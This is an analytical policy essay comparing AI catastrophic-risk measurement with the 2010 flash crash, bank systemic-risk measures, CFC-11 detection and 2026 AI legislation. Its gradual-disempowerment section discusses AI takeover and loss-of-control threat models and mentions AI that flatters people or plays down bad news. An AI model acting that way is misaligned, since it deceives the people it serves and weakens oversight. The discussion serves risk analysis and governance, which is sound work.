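The two US market regulators described the order of events in their official report that September. Prices were already falling at 2:32 p.m., when an investment firm's automated program began to sell 75,000 stock-index futures (contracts whose value follows the market), worth about $4.1 billion. High-speed trading programs bought many of them and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume of trading, and because the seller's program set its pace by volume, it sold faster. At 2:45 the futures exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five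 seconds. Prices soon steadied and then recovered most of the loss.

People still disagree about whom to blame. The regulators gave the large seller a prominent part in their account, but the exchange objected that the firm's orders were a small share of trading at the time. In 2015, US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, which made it look as if many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to this kind of manipulation in 2016. But he had used similar methods on many other days when no crash followed, so his conduct can't be the whole explanation.

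A third view blames the way the market worked. Hammond and colleagues report that later research concluded high-speed programs did not cause the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances between buyers and sellers. These explanations are compatible. A big sale and a dishonest trader may both have disrupted a market that had become fragile, and punishing either the seller or the trader would have left the market just as fragile.

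A test of one trading program would probably have shown it buying and selling sensibly at ordinary prices. Inspectors looking at one firm might have caught Sarao, or questioned the seller's decision to ignore price, but they could not have seen how the other programs would respond. The exchange could see the combined effect, and its pause worked without anyone having to decide who was at fault.

Hammond and colleagues worry that the same problem could grow if a few frontier models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. The crash is limited evidence about catastrophe, because the market recovered within the hour. A pause would help much less if the agents had released something that people couldn't take back.

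### Losing influence slowly

A slow failure might offer no obvious moment to pause. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by Andrew Critch, tells an earlier version of the story about automated companies in *TASRA*, which he co-wrote. RAAP is his term for a process that continues in much the same way whichever agents carry it out. The main example is competitive pressure to produce, which would continue even if any single company replaced its managers.

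One objection to the story is that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would be just as automated and efficient as its rivals. It is hard to say when such a company would start using its resources against the shareholders' interests. The best reply is probably that the harm comes from all the companies together. Shareholders may profit from their own company's factory and still suffer from the air and water pollution of ten thousand factories. An audit of one company could therefore find that its AI did exactly what the owners wanted, even if the companies together were harming them.

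Kasirzadeh, who criticised Anthropic's first definition of catastrophe, separates decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by one powerful system, from accumulative ones. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) explains that in an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a disaster. For instance, years of fabricated news might make people distrust official warnings, so that a cyberattack they could once have coped with becomes deadly. A grader might record each disruption as a minor incident at a different company, and testing a model would not show how much more strain society could bear.

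Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most developed version of this argument. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
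3. If AI does that work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others, as when companies use their wealth to change the laws that restrain them.
6. If the losses continue together, people could become unable to obtain resources or affect decisions, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

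The argument depends largely on the second claim. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes, and on soldiers who might refuse an order, has practical reasons to keep both reasonably content. If it got its revenue from automated companies and its security from machines, it would have fewer such reasons, even if elections continued. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent.

This account requires AI to become good enough to replace most human work, but it doesn't require any AI system to seize power or disobey anyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. Given the pace of progress in 2026, that assumption looks easier to accept than their assumptions about politics.

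### Could owners and voters step in?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that people would keep more power than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. People might earn no wages, but some would still own the companies and computers, and AI could invest the proceeds for them. If AI systems somehow earned income of their own, governments could tax more than half of it and give it to people. As consumers with money, people would also still influence what culture AI produced.

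The notes accept that wealth and power might end up with very few people, but their author doubts that those few would lose control as well. Only a small number of countries and companies lead in AI, and their leaders could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and then agree to change course. The process would be slow enough to give them time. The author guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI does what people intend, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what people intend.

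Defenders of the argument reply that property and taxes are only as secure as the state that enforces them, and the state is one of the institutions that would need people less. People can also keep formal control after losing real power. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, although he has little say in how the government spends it. Leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that kept them rich for life and left AI in charge afterwards. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the gains.

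The example of English kings also supports the other side. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war and beheaded Charles I, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of influence. Still, the example suggests that the formal right to make decisions gives people little protection once others no longer depend on them.

A separate objection is to the fifth claim, that losses in one area contribute to losses in others. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen but don't measure how strong the effect is. The link between areas could also work in people's favour, since they start with both wealth and votes and can use each to protect the other.

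A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the strength matters. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, that this costs them k times as much influence over politics, that the political loss then costs them k times as much again in the economy, and so on. As long as k is below 1, the losses add up to 10/(1 − k):

| Strength of the feedback, k | Total loss from the first 10 points |
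|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit until people have no influence left |

Society could probably manage an initial loss at 0.2, but the same loss would be ruinous at 0.9. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, or whether one number could describe the process. Kulveit and colleagues propose collecting some of the missing evidence, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital.

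How much company grades could help depends partly on whether the harm requires flawed AI, which is disputed. According to the notes, the convincing versions of the argument require AI that serves people imperfectly, perhaps by flattering them or playing down bad news, except those that end with a few people holding all the power. A developer can test for such faults, and a grader can compare the results. But if institutions would stop needing people even when AI did exactly what its owners asked, every developer could pass those tests. The first signs would then appear in wages, tax receipts and election promises, which no AI company is in a position to report.

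## Banking and the ozone layer: measuring a total before assigning blame

Nobody has a reliable figure for the combined risk from all AI developers, or for how much society depends on their systems. Before the 2008 crisis, financial regulators also examined banks one at a time and had no good estimate of the risk to the whole financial system. Economists have since proposed several ways to estimate that risk and divide it among banks. Atmospheric scientists have an easier task with some banned gases because they can measure the total directly in the air. In 2018, their measurements revealed emissions that were inconsistent with officially reported production.

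### Sound banks in a fragile system

Microprudential supervisors check whether each bank could survive its own losses, while macroprudential supervisors check whether the financial system as a whole could keep working. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, contrast two failing firms. In 1995 the Bank of England let the merchant bank Barings collapse because it correctly expected no material effect on other banks. In September 2008 the US authorities rescued the insurer AIG because they feared that its collapse would damage the whole economy.

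A hypothetical bank shows how the two kinds of supervision can reach different conclusions. It has assets of 1,000, financed by 900 of debt and 100 of equity, the owners' stake that absorbs losses first. Its equity is 10% of its assets, and the required minimum is 8%, so a supervisor passes it. Then another bank in trouble has to quickly sell the same kind of mortgage securities that the first bank holds. Their price drops, which cuts the value of the first bank's assets by 5%. Its equity halves to 50, or 5.3% of its remaining assets. To return to 8% without raising new money, it would have to sell about 325 of assets and repay debt, which would push prices down again for every bank that holds the same assets.

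Before 2008, many banks held similar assets, so one bank's forced sale caused losses at the others. Many also funded long-term assets with short-term loans, and when lenders refused to renew the loans, the banks had to sell whatever they could. Adrian and Brunnermeier's *CoVaR* notes that a bank that hoards cash in a panic may be acting prudently, even though the system suffers if every bank does it. It describes a group of small banks with the same holdings and kind of funding as "systemic as a herd". The failure of one might not matter by itself, but whatever ruins it will probably ruin the others too.

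Calm markets made this harder to see. Banks tend to take more risk when prices are stable, which is also when measures based on recent price movements show the least risk. Official capital ratios also gave the misleading impression that banks had large enough equity cushions, according to *Systemic Risk Measures* (Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret, 2024).

### The system's losses when one bank is in distress

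Banks commonly describe their own risk with value at risk, a level of loss that they expect to exceed only rarely, such as in one week out of a hundred. Adrian and Brunnermeier apply the idea to the whole financial system. CoVaR is the system's value at risk given that a particular bank is in a particular state. Their main measure, ΔCoVaR, compares two states:

ΔCoVaR = system's loss level when the bank is in distress − system's loss level when the bank is in its median state

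Suppose the system's one-in-a-hundred weekly loss is 6% when bank A is having an ordinary week and 10% when A is in distress. A's ΔCoVaR is then 4 percentage points. Bank B might be more likely to fail than A, but if that loss rises only from 6% to 7% when B is in distress, B's ΔCoVaR is 1 point. Adrian and Brunnermeier found that large US institutions' own risk was a poor guide to their ΔCoVaR, and concluded that regulators who looked only at each institution's own risk would overlook some excessive risk-taking.

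They estimated the measure from weekly share prices for 1,823 American financial firms between 1971 and 2013. For each firm, they fitted a line relating its losses to the system's losses in very bad weeks. If the slope is 0.25, and the firm loses 16% in a week of distress and nothing in a median week, ΔCoVaR is 0.25 × 16, or 4 percentage points.

ΔCoVaR measures how much the system's risk rises when a firm is in distress. A venture capital firm would probably suffer badly in a financial crisis, but its ΔCoVaR is low because its own bad weeks have little to do with the system's. Reversing the condition, to measure how much the firm loses when the system is in distress, would give a high figure and could make a harmless firm look dangerous.

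A high ΔCoVaR doesn't prove that a bank harms the others. Two banks may both lose money because house prices fall, even if neither weakened the other. The measure is useful for finding groups of banks that tend to lose money together, since each gets a high figure, but it is a poor basis for blame. Adrian and Brunnermeier themselves advise against using it as a regulatory target or to set bank taxes.

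### How much capital would be missing in a crisis

Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, start from a crisis and estimate how much capital each firm would then lack:

SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × equity × (1 − expected equity loss in a crisis)

The fraction k is the share of its assets that a firm should hold as equity, usually 8%. For the invented bank, with 900 of debt, 100 of equity and an expected equity loss of 50%, this gives

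SRISK = 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 100 × 0.5 = 72 − 46 = 26

Before the crisis, the bank needed 80 of equity and had 100. After the loss, it has 950 of assets and should hold 8% of that, or 76, as equity. It has 50, so it is 26 short. Ten such banks could all pass an inspection today and together be 260 short in a crisis.

Brownlees and Engle define a crisis as a stock market fall of more than 10% within a month. To get a total for the system, they add up firms' capital shortfalls and ignore firms with a surplus, because spare capital at a healthy bank is unlikely to reach a failing one in time.

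The total depends heavily on k. NYU Stern, the business school that publishes SRISK rankings, uses 8% for most of the world but 5.5% for Europe, where accounting standards differ. At 5.5%, the invented bank's shortfall would be about 2 instead of 26. Brownlees and Engle found that the ranking of firms changed little across reasonable values of k, so the measure is more reliable for comparing banks than for estimating the size of the danger.

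### Dividing a total among banks

Supervisors worried about the whole system still have to act on individual banks. Tarashev and colleagues therefore divide the system's total risk among banks using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out what a group produces together. A bank's share is the average risk it adds across all the groups of banks it could join.

Their three-party example also works for banks. Suppose A, B and C each carry a risk of 4 alone. Together, A and B carry 9, A and C carry 10, B and C carry 11, and all three carry 15. The separate risks add up to only 12, so the other 3 come from interactions between the banks. Bank A adds 4 alone, 5 to B, 6 to C, and 4 to B and C together. Its average addition to a single other bank is 5.5. Averaging 4, 5.5 and 4 gives A's share of the total risk, which is 4.5.

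| Bank | Risk alone | Average added to one other bank | Added to both others | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The shares add up to 15. A supervisor who examined the banks separately would have rated them equally risky and missed a fifth of the total.

The same arithmetic helps with the earlier case of two AI models that can each supply the step an attacker lacks. If the risk is 10 whether one or both models are available, each has a marginal risk of zero when the other is already available. The Shapley value assigns 5 to each developer, which is the average of the 10 its model adds when it comes first and the 0 it adds when it comes second.

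Tarashev and colleagues also simulated a system of 20 equally large banks, and this is the closest that any of the banking work comes to the critics' complaint about grades. Every bank had a 0.1% chance of failing throughout. The researchers changed only how strongly ten of the banks, group A, depended on a common source of risk, such as lending to the same industries. Total risk is the system's average loss in the worst 0.2% of outcomes:

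| Group A's dependence on the common risk | Each bank's chance of failing | Total risk, as a share of the system's size | Group A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 4.0% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.1% | 6.8% | 60% |

Total risk rose by 70% while no bank became more likely to fail, so a grade based on each bank's own chance of failure would not have changed. The part of the total attributed to the other ten banks also rose, from about 2.2% of the system's size to 2.7%, although they had changed nothing. A Shapley share therefore does not measure only a bank's own conduct, and a bank could fairly object to a penalty that grew because of what its competitors did.

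Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016) proved in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* that, all else equal, a bank's share of the system's risk grows more than proportionally with its size. In one of the earlier simulations, three big banks made up 40% of a system and accounted for 68% of its risk.

Garratt, Webber and Willison, in *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk*, adapt the method to a system that is in danger once total losses pass a critical threshold. That seems a better fit for the accumulative catastrophes Kasirzadeh describes, in which society copes with each disruption until it can't cope with another. But using the method this way would require knowing roughly where the threshold is.

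The larger obstacle for AI is that calculating the Shapley value requires a risk figure for every possible group of companies. The nine companies in the AI Safety Index can form 511 groups, including each company on its own, and nobody has a dependable figure for any of them.

### How well the measures predicted trouble

SRISK has a mixed record on 2008. In the first quarter of 2005, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers already ranked among the firms with the largest expected shortfalls, and all five were later important in the crisis. But Citigroup and AIG looked adequately capitalised until July 2007. The total shortfall also stayed close to $100 billion until that month, then roughly quadrupled in half a year and peaked at about $800 billion after Lehman collapsed in September 2008. Supervisors would have had more than three years' warning about Lehman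 from the ranking and about fourteen months' warning about the system from the total.

Brownlees and Engle calculated each month's figure using only data available at the time. But economists had designed the formula after the crisis, which made the test easier to pass. Adrian and Brunnermeier report that a forward-looking version of ΔCoVaR, based on data up to the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR observed during the crisis. This is encouraging, but predicting later values of the same measure is less useful than predicting failures.

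Acharya and colleagues ran a broader test on American data from 1927 to 2023. Their data since 1959 covered 1,131 banks, of which 51 failed. They scored each measure on how well it separated banks that would fail within a year from banks that wouldn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. SRISK, divided by the bank's market value, scored 0.91. A bank's leverage, its assets relative to the market value of its equity, scored 0.89 and requires no estimate of what would happen in a crisis.

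They then added the measures to an existing model based mostly on banks' accounts, using a somewhat different sample. The best combination of market measures raised the model's score from 0.84 to 0.90, but adding the ordinary ratio of book equity to assets instead raised it to 0.89, so most of the improvement was available from the accounts. Acharya and Brunnermeier helped invent the measures they were testing. Predicting which banks will fail is also a different task from predicting when the whole system will fail.

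Critics have also found problems with the formulas. A research note from the Federal Reserve (2020) argues that SRISK is generally too low because the expected shortfall can include surpluses, counted as negative shortfalls. If a bank is equally likely to end a crisis with a shortfall of 30 or a surplus of 20, the average is a shortfall of 5. But the surplus in the milder crisis can't cover the shortfall in the worse one, and counting that surplus as zero would raise the average to 15. Iyengar, Luo and colleagues (2017) object that SRISK relies on share prices without much checking against firms' financial statements.

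Brownlees and Engle discuss a less favourable study by Stefano Giglio and co-authors, which found that many measures of systemic risk did not predict severe economic downturns. They reply that the study did not include SRISK and that its data, from 1946 to 2011, contained only a few financial crises. The second point is fair, but it also weakens the favourable results. Even with a century of share prices, economists have too few crises to be sure which measure is best.

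### A banned gas in the air

CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used mostly in insulating foam, destroys ozone high in the atmosphere. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to stop producing it by 2010, and they had reported close to zero production since 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, but the leaks should shrink as less of it remains in the foam.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, measured the concentration of CFC-11 in the air at sites far from any factory. The gas lasts about 57.5 years on average, so without new emissions its concentration would fall by about 1.7% a year. It fell by 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, and by only 0.4% a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. Emissions were replacing a growing share of the gas that the atmosphere destroyed. Montzka and colleagues estimated that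 emissions rose from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016.

They had to consider whether the atmosphere itself had changed. Their detailed simulations suggested that shifts in air circulation explained part of the slowdown, and that the true increase in emissions might be only half as large. But circulation could not explain all of it, since the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, and no simulation with constant emissions reproduced that. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air that was rich in CFC-11 was now also rich in other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. The observatory had recorded no link this strong before 2013.

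Old foam was an unlikely explanation because it would have had to leak about twice as fast as it had 15 years before. Demolition was also unlikely, since it should have released the gas first in rich countries, which had used most of it in the 1970s, and American emissions had fallen. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it. They could identify the part of the world where this was happening but could not identify a company.

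Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced at least 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China. They used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, which were close enough to detect plumes from particular regions, but the measurements couldn't show which industry was responsible. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the Environmental Investigation Agency and the New York Times had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, and the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants.

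Emissions then fell quickly. Later estimates, which correct for changes in air circulation, give this sequence:

| Period | World, tonnes a year | Eastern China, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| 2014–2018 (eastern China: 2014–2017) | 69,000 | about 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

China had announced new inspections and stricter enforcement in the meantime, and the fall came before the pandemic slowed industry, so enforcement is the most likely cause. But the inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production compared with the increase in the air. Part of the global rise also came from places the stations couldn't pinpoint. The University of Bristol quotes one of the scientists, Ray Weiss, as saying the treaty's members were expanding air measurements in important regions as a direct result.

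The case is a success, but a slow one, since emissions began to rise in 2013 and the first study appeared in 2018. Much of the new gas probably went into foam, where air measurements can't detect it until it leaks. Estimates of how much the illegal production added to this stock range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes, so a large part of the problem remained uncertain even though total emissions were well measured.

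### What AI lacks

The two cases address different parts of the critics' argument. With CFC-11, somebody had broken the rules, and air measurements showed the official reports were incomplete. No factory had to cooperate or answer a survey. An equivalent for AI would reveal a dangerous developer that no scorecard covered. The banking measures deal with the harder case, where every bank may have followed the rules and reported honestly. The 2010 flash crash was a smaller failure of this kind.

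| What the measurement needs | Banking | CFC-11 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A total | Market losses and missing capital | Gas in the air | None for catastrophic risk |
| Repeated data | Decades of share prices and several crises | Air samples since the 1970s | Capability tests, which soon go out of date |
| A body able to act | Central banks and supervisors | Treaty members and their governments | Some governments, within their own borders |

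The lack of a total is the most serious gap. Emissions of CFC-11 can be added up because a tonne does much the same damage whoever emits it, and losses at different banks can be added up in dollars. AI has no such unit. For example, the number of models able to help with a cyberattack could double without doubling the danger if the new ones added nothing that attackers couldn't already get.

Better data would help, but only up to a point. Researchers can repeat the same tests on each new model, and several kinds of indicator might track parts of the risk. However, they have no series of AI catastrophes to check those indicators against, whereas Acharya and colleagues could check theirs against bank failures. A measure of total AI risk will therefore have to rely more on theory and smaller incidents, which may not resemble catastrophes.

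The third gap is partial. A government can make a company in its own country withdraw a closed model, as the United States did with Anthropic, but no institution can do that to every developer. The Montreal Protocol didn't give anyone direct power over Chinese factories either, but its members could put pressure on China, which had agreed to the ban and had its own inspectors.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, bring the financial idea of systemic risk to AI. They criticise definitions that rest on how advanced a single model is, since research on finance looks mainly at interactions. They distinguish four levels at which a systemic failure could arise:

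- one model fails, and hundreds of services depend on it
- several models fail together, perhaps because they learned from similar data
- a model interacts badly with a large platform, such as a social network
- a model becomes part of an institution, such as a police force or a bank, and weakens it

The first level resembles the failure of a very large bank, and the second resembles the herd of similar banks. Hacker and colleagues sort these risks but don't provide a figure like ΔCoVaR to measure their size. Many of their examples concern discrimination and public debate, which can do great harm without leading to a catastrophe. They also report another scholar's view that financial regulators have had clearer mandates and indicators than the people who must now apply the term "systemic risk" to AI.

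Even before anyone has measured the total risk, graders could borrow SRISK's idea of estimating how a bank would fare in a general crisis. The invented bank looked sound only because its supervisor measured it in normal times. A scorecard could assess which protections each AI company would keep if its strongest competitor dropped its own. Part of Anthropic's answer is in its written policy, under which its two promises to delay a model apply only if it has a clear lead. If most other companies gave similar answers, their present grades, like that bank's 10%, would offer little reassurance about how they would fare under pressure.

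## Laws: regulating the model, the company or the pace

Unlike a scorecard, a law can require a company to keep its protections under pressure. Which risks the law can address depends on what legislators choose to regulate. The European Union regulates individual models, while California and New York regulate large developers. One draft bill in the US Congress would let a regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, which comes closer to regulating the industry as a whole.

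### Europe: risk as a property of one model

The EU's AI Act borrows the term "systemic risk" from finance but attaches it to single general-purpose models. As Hacker and colleagues explain, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It significantly affects the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.
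- It can spread at scale through the products and services that companies build on the model.

EU regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that even a model as capable as Kimi K2.5 falls below the EU threshold. The European Commission can still designate such a model, but it has to justify each designation.

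The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A provider that follows the Code of Practice of July 2025 is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the Code covers. The Code names four risks for every provider to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

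The Code lets a provider skip outside evaluation of a risk if its model is at least as safe as a reference model. The reference model's risks must be acceptable and the provider must know that model well, so it will usually be one of the provider's own. This rule is stricter than the competitor clauses in companies' frameworks, because a rival's careless release doesn't qualify as a reference.

The Act's definition allows a looser comparison. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broad reading, but they conclude that a risk probably counts as systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. If the best models give an attacker a 5% chance of success and older ones give 1%, the risk qualifies. If cheaper models also give a 5% chance a year later, the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models, even though many more people can now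 exploit it. A model can also lose its classification when better ones appear, even if it is no safer. The Seoul pledge had a similar gap.

Harm from several models is even harder to fit into the definition. Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act leaves out interactions between agents and, because it focuses on advanced models, failures of ordinary AI inside institutions such as banks. The Code lists "compounding effects" among the features that can make a risk systemic, so a conscientious provider could consider interactions. But each provider's duties concern its own model, and nobody has to test how models from different providers behave together.

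Hacker and colleagues prefer the EU's Digital Services Act on this point. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced their technology is. They propose defining systemic risk broadly and then stating separately which providers have duties, since legislators may have good reasons to exempt small companies. That would make it clearer what the law leaves out, but someone would still need to be made responsible for measuring the risk it doesn't cover.

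### California and New York: risk as the conduct of large companies

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, places most of its duties on developers with high revenue, as California's SB 53 does. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California normally gives them 15 days.

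These laws should make scorecards more accurate, because companies have to publish much of what graders look for. But they share the scorecards' main limitation. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one where a developer's model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Those thresholds are low for a catastrophe, but the definition still excludes a gradual loss of human influence, because that wouldn't happen in a single incident.

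The best-known argument for regulating companies is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan. They argue that computing thresholds are becoming a poor guide to what a model can do, partly because developers now get large improvements from methods other than a bigger initial training run. They also argue that many risks come from a company's activities as a whole, such as how it uses unreleased models or protects its research secrets. They suggest a law could apply to companies that spend very large sums on AI research, which would cover a few sophisticated firms but not start-ups.

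Critics of company-based rules can reply that a company's size is also a poor guide to danger. California's expert report cautioned that size thresholds could miss developers like DeepSeek. Revenue is a particularly weak measure for companies that publish their weights, because they give away the product. Spending is a better measure, but it gets less reliable as training gets cheaper. Company-based rules therefore suit the months when only the largest spenders have a dangerous capability, and they become less useful as that capability spreads.

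A fixed computing threshold can also cover too many companies. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks objected to a draft bill that set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, which he said would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of harmless start-ups will cross such a threshold, while developers who use computing more efficiently may build dangerous models below it.

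### Washington in 2026: licensing without a licence

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers would give the government access up to 30 days before release, and the order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the government now licenses models in practice.

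Officials who see every leading American model before release could consider them together, for instance by counting how many companies already have a dangerous capability. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether officials make such comparisons. Without a published standard, a grader can't tell whether officials held back a model because its developer was careless or because the model was unusually capable.

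### Three bills before Congress

By the start of December, Congress had three serious proposals for a formal system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
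| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards |
| Limit on the pace of progress | None | None | The regulator could require one |

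Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest proposal. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Legislators' willingness to let states go further is recent, since an earlier version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing new rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk.

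That earlier version, the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), requires careful work from each company but leaves the total uncontrolled. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish reports on its models. A developer that has also spent $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, needs a safety framework and a yearly audit. At $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, it must hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies meet these highest thresholds.

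The verifier has to judge whether a company's precautions are enough to make each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Ten similar models could each pass this test but fail it together. Suppose each model would bring benefits worth 10 on its own and expected harm of 6, so each passes. If the models mostly do the same work, their combined benefits might be only 30, while their expected harm adds up to 60.

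The July text is also ambiguous about baselines. It covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that anything a downloadable model can do is already available. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if people can find the information outside an AI model. If that rule also applied to assistance, a developer could not use another company's open release to justify its own, and the baseline would stop rising with every new model.

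In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model for up to 45 days, or for 90 days after a formal finding. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that this would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order there. The voluntary system of 2026 lacks this protection against arbitrary decisions. But the order would apply to only one developer's model, so it would be better suited to containing a dangerous model than to slowing a dangerous race between developers.

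MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing a model. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that Congress needs to require independent monitors at every company. A universal rule would remove one reason for competitor clauses, because a company that accepts monitors would no longer have to worry that a domestic rival will refuse them. A regulator that approves models one at a time would still have to decide how many dangerous capabilities the country can tolerate in total.

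### How a limit on pace would work

The SAFE draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. The center could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

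Such a limit applies whether or not anyone is negligent. In Gan's model of the race, a common rule on computing power reduced the danger far more than extra safety research did. SAFE's wording puts the limit on each company, but if every leading company has one, the best model in the country can't improve faster than the limits allow.

A limit on how much each company's capabilities can grow in a year slows the leading company, but it doesn't stop others from reaching a dangerous ability. Suppose four companies score 170, 165, 160 and 150 on a capability index, and each can gain at most 10 points a year. After a year, the highest possible score is 180, however hard they compete. But if a dangerous ability appears at 168, the number of companies that have it could rise from one to three.

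A ceiling of 175 would instead let the other three companies catch up with the leader. When the regulator removed it, all four would start almost level, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong and colleagues' model when teams know each other's capabilities. A regulator would therefore do better to raise the ceiling slowly than to remove it.

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used, has proposed several ways to set a limit. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four options and call them tentative:

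| Option | Example | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving models | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | How companies use their computers |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies publish | How companies use their computers, and whether capabilities are still growing too fast |
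| Only older models may automate AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Each model's age, and which models do the research |
| Maximum level of risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company each month | The chance of a catastrophe |

The second option would leave only 5% of a company's computing power for everything else, including research on capabilities. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so they would gain little by disguising capability research as safety work, because rivals could read it. Auditors would therefore not need to decide whether a project improved safety. The third option resembles the waiting period Amodei proposed, but nine months is far longer than the 14 days Anthropic has agreed to try alone.

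Lifland and colleagues think a maximum level of risk would be ideal if assessors could apply it well, since a company could advance faster by making its models safer. They admit that the judgements would be subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse them. As with the Seoul thresholds, a limit for each company doesn't limit the total risk. Five companies with independent risks of 1% a month would together have a risk of about 45% over a year.

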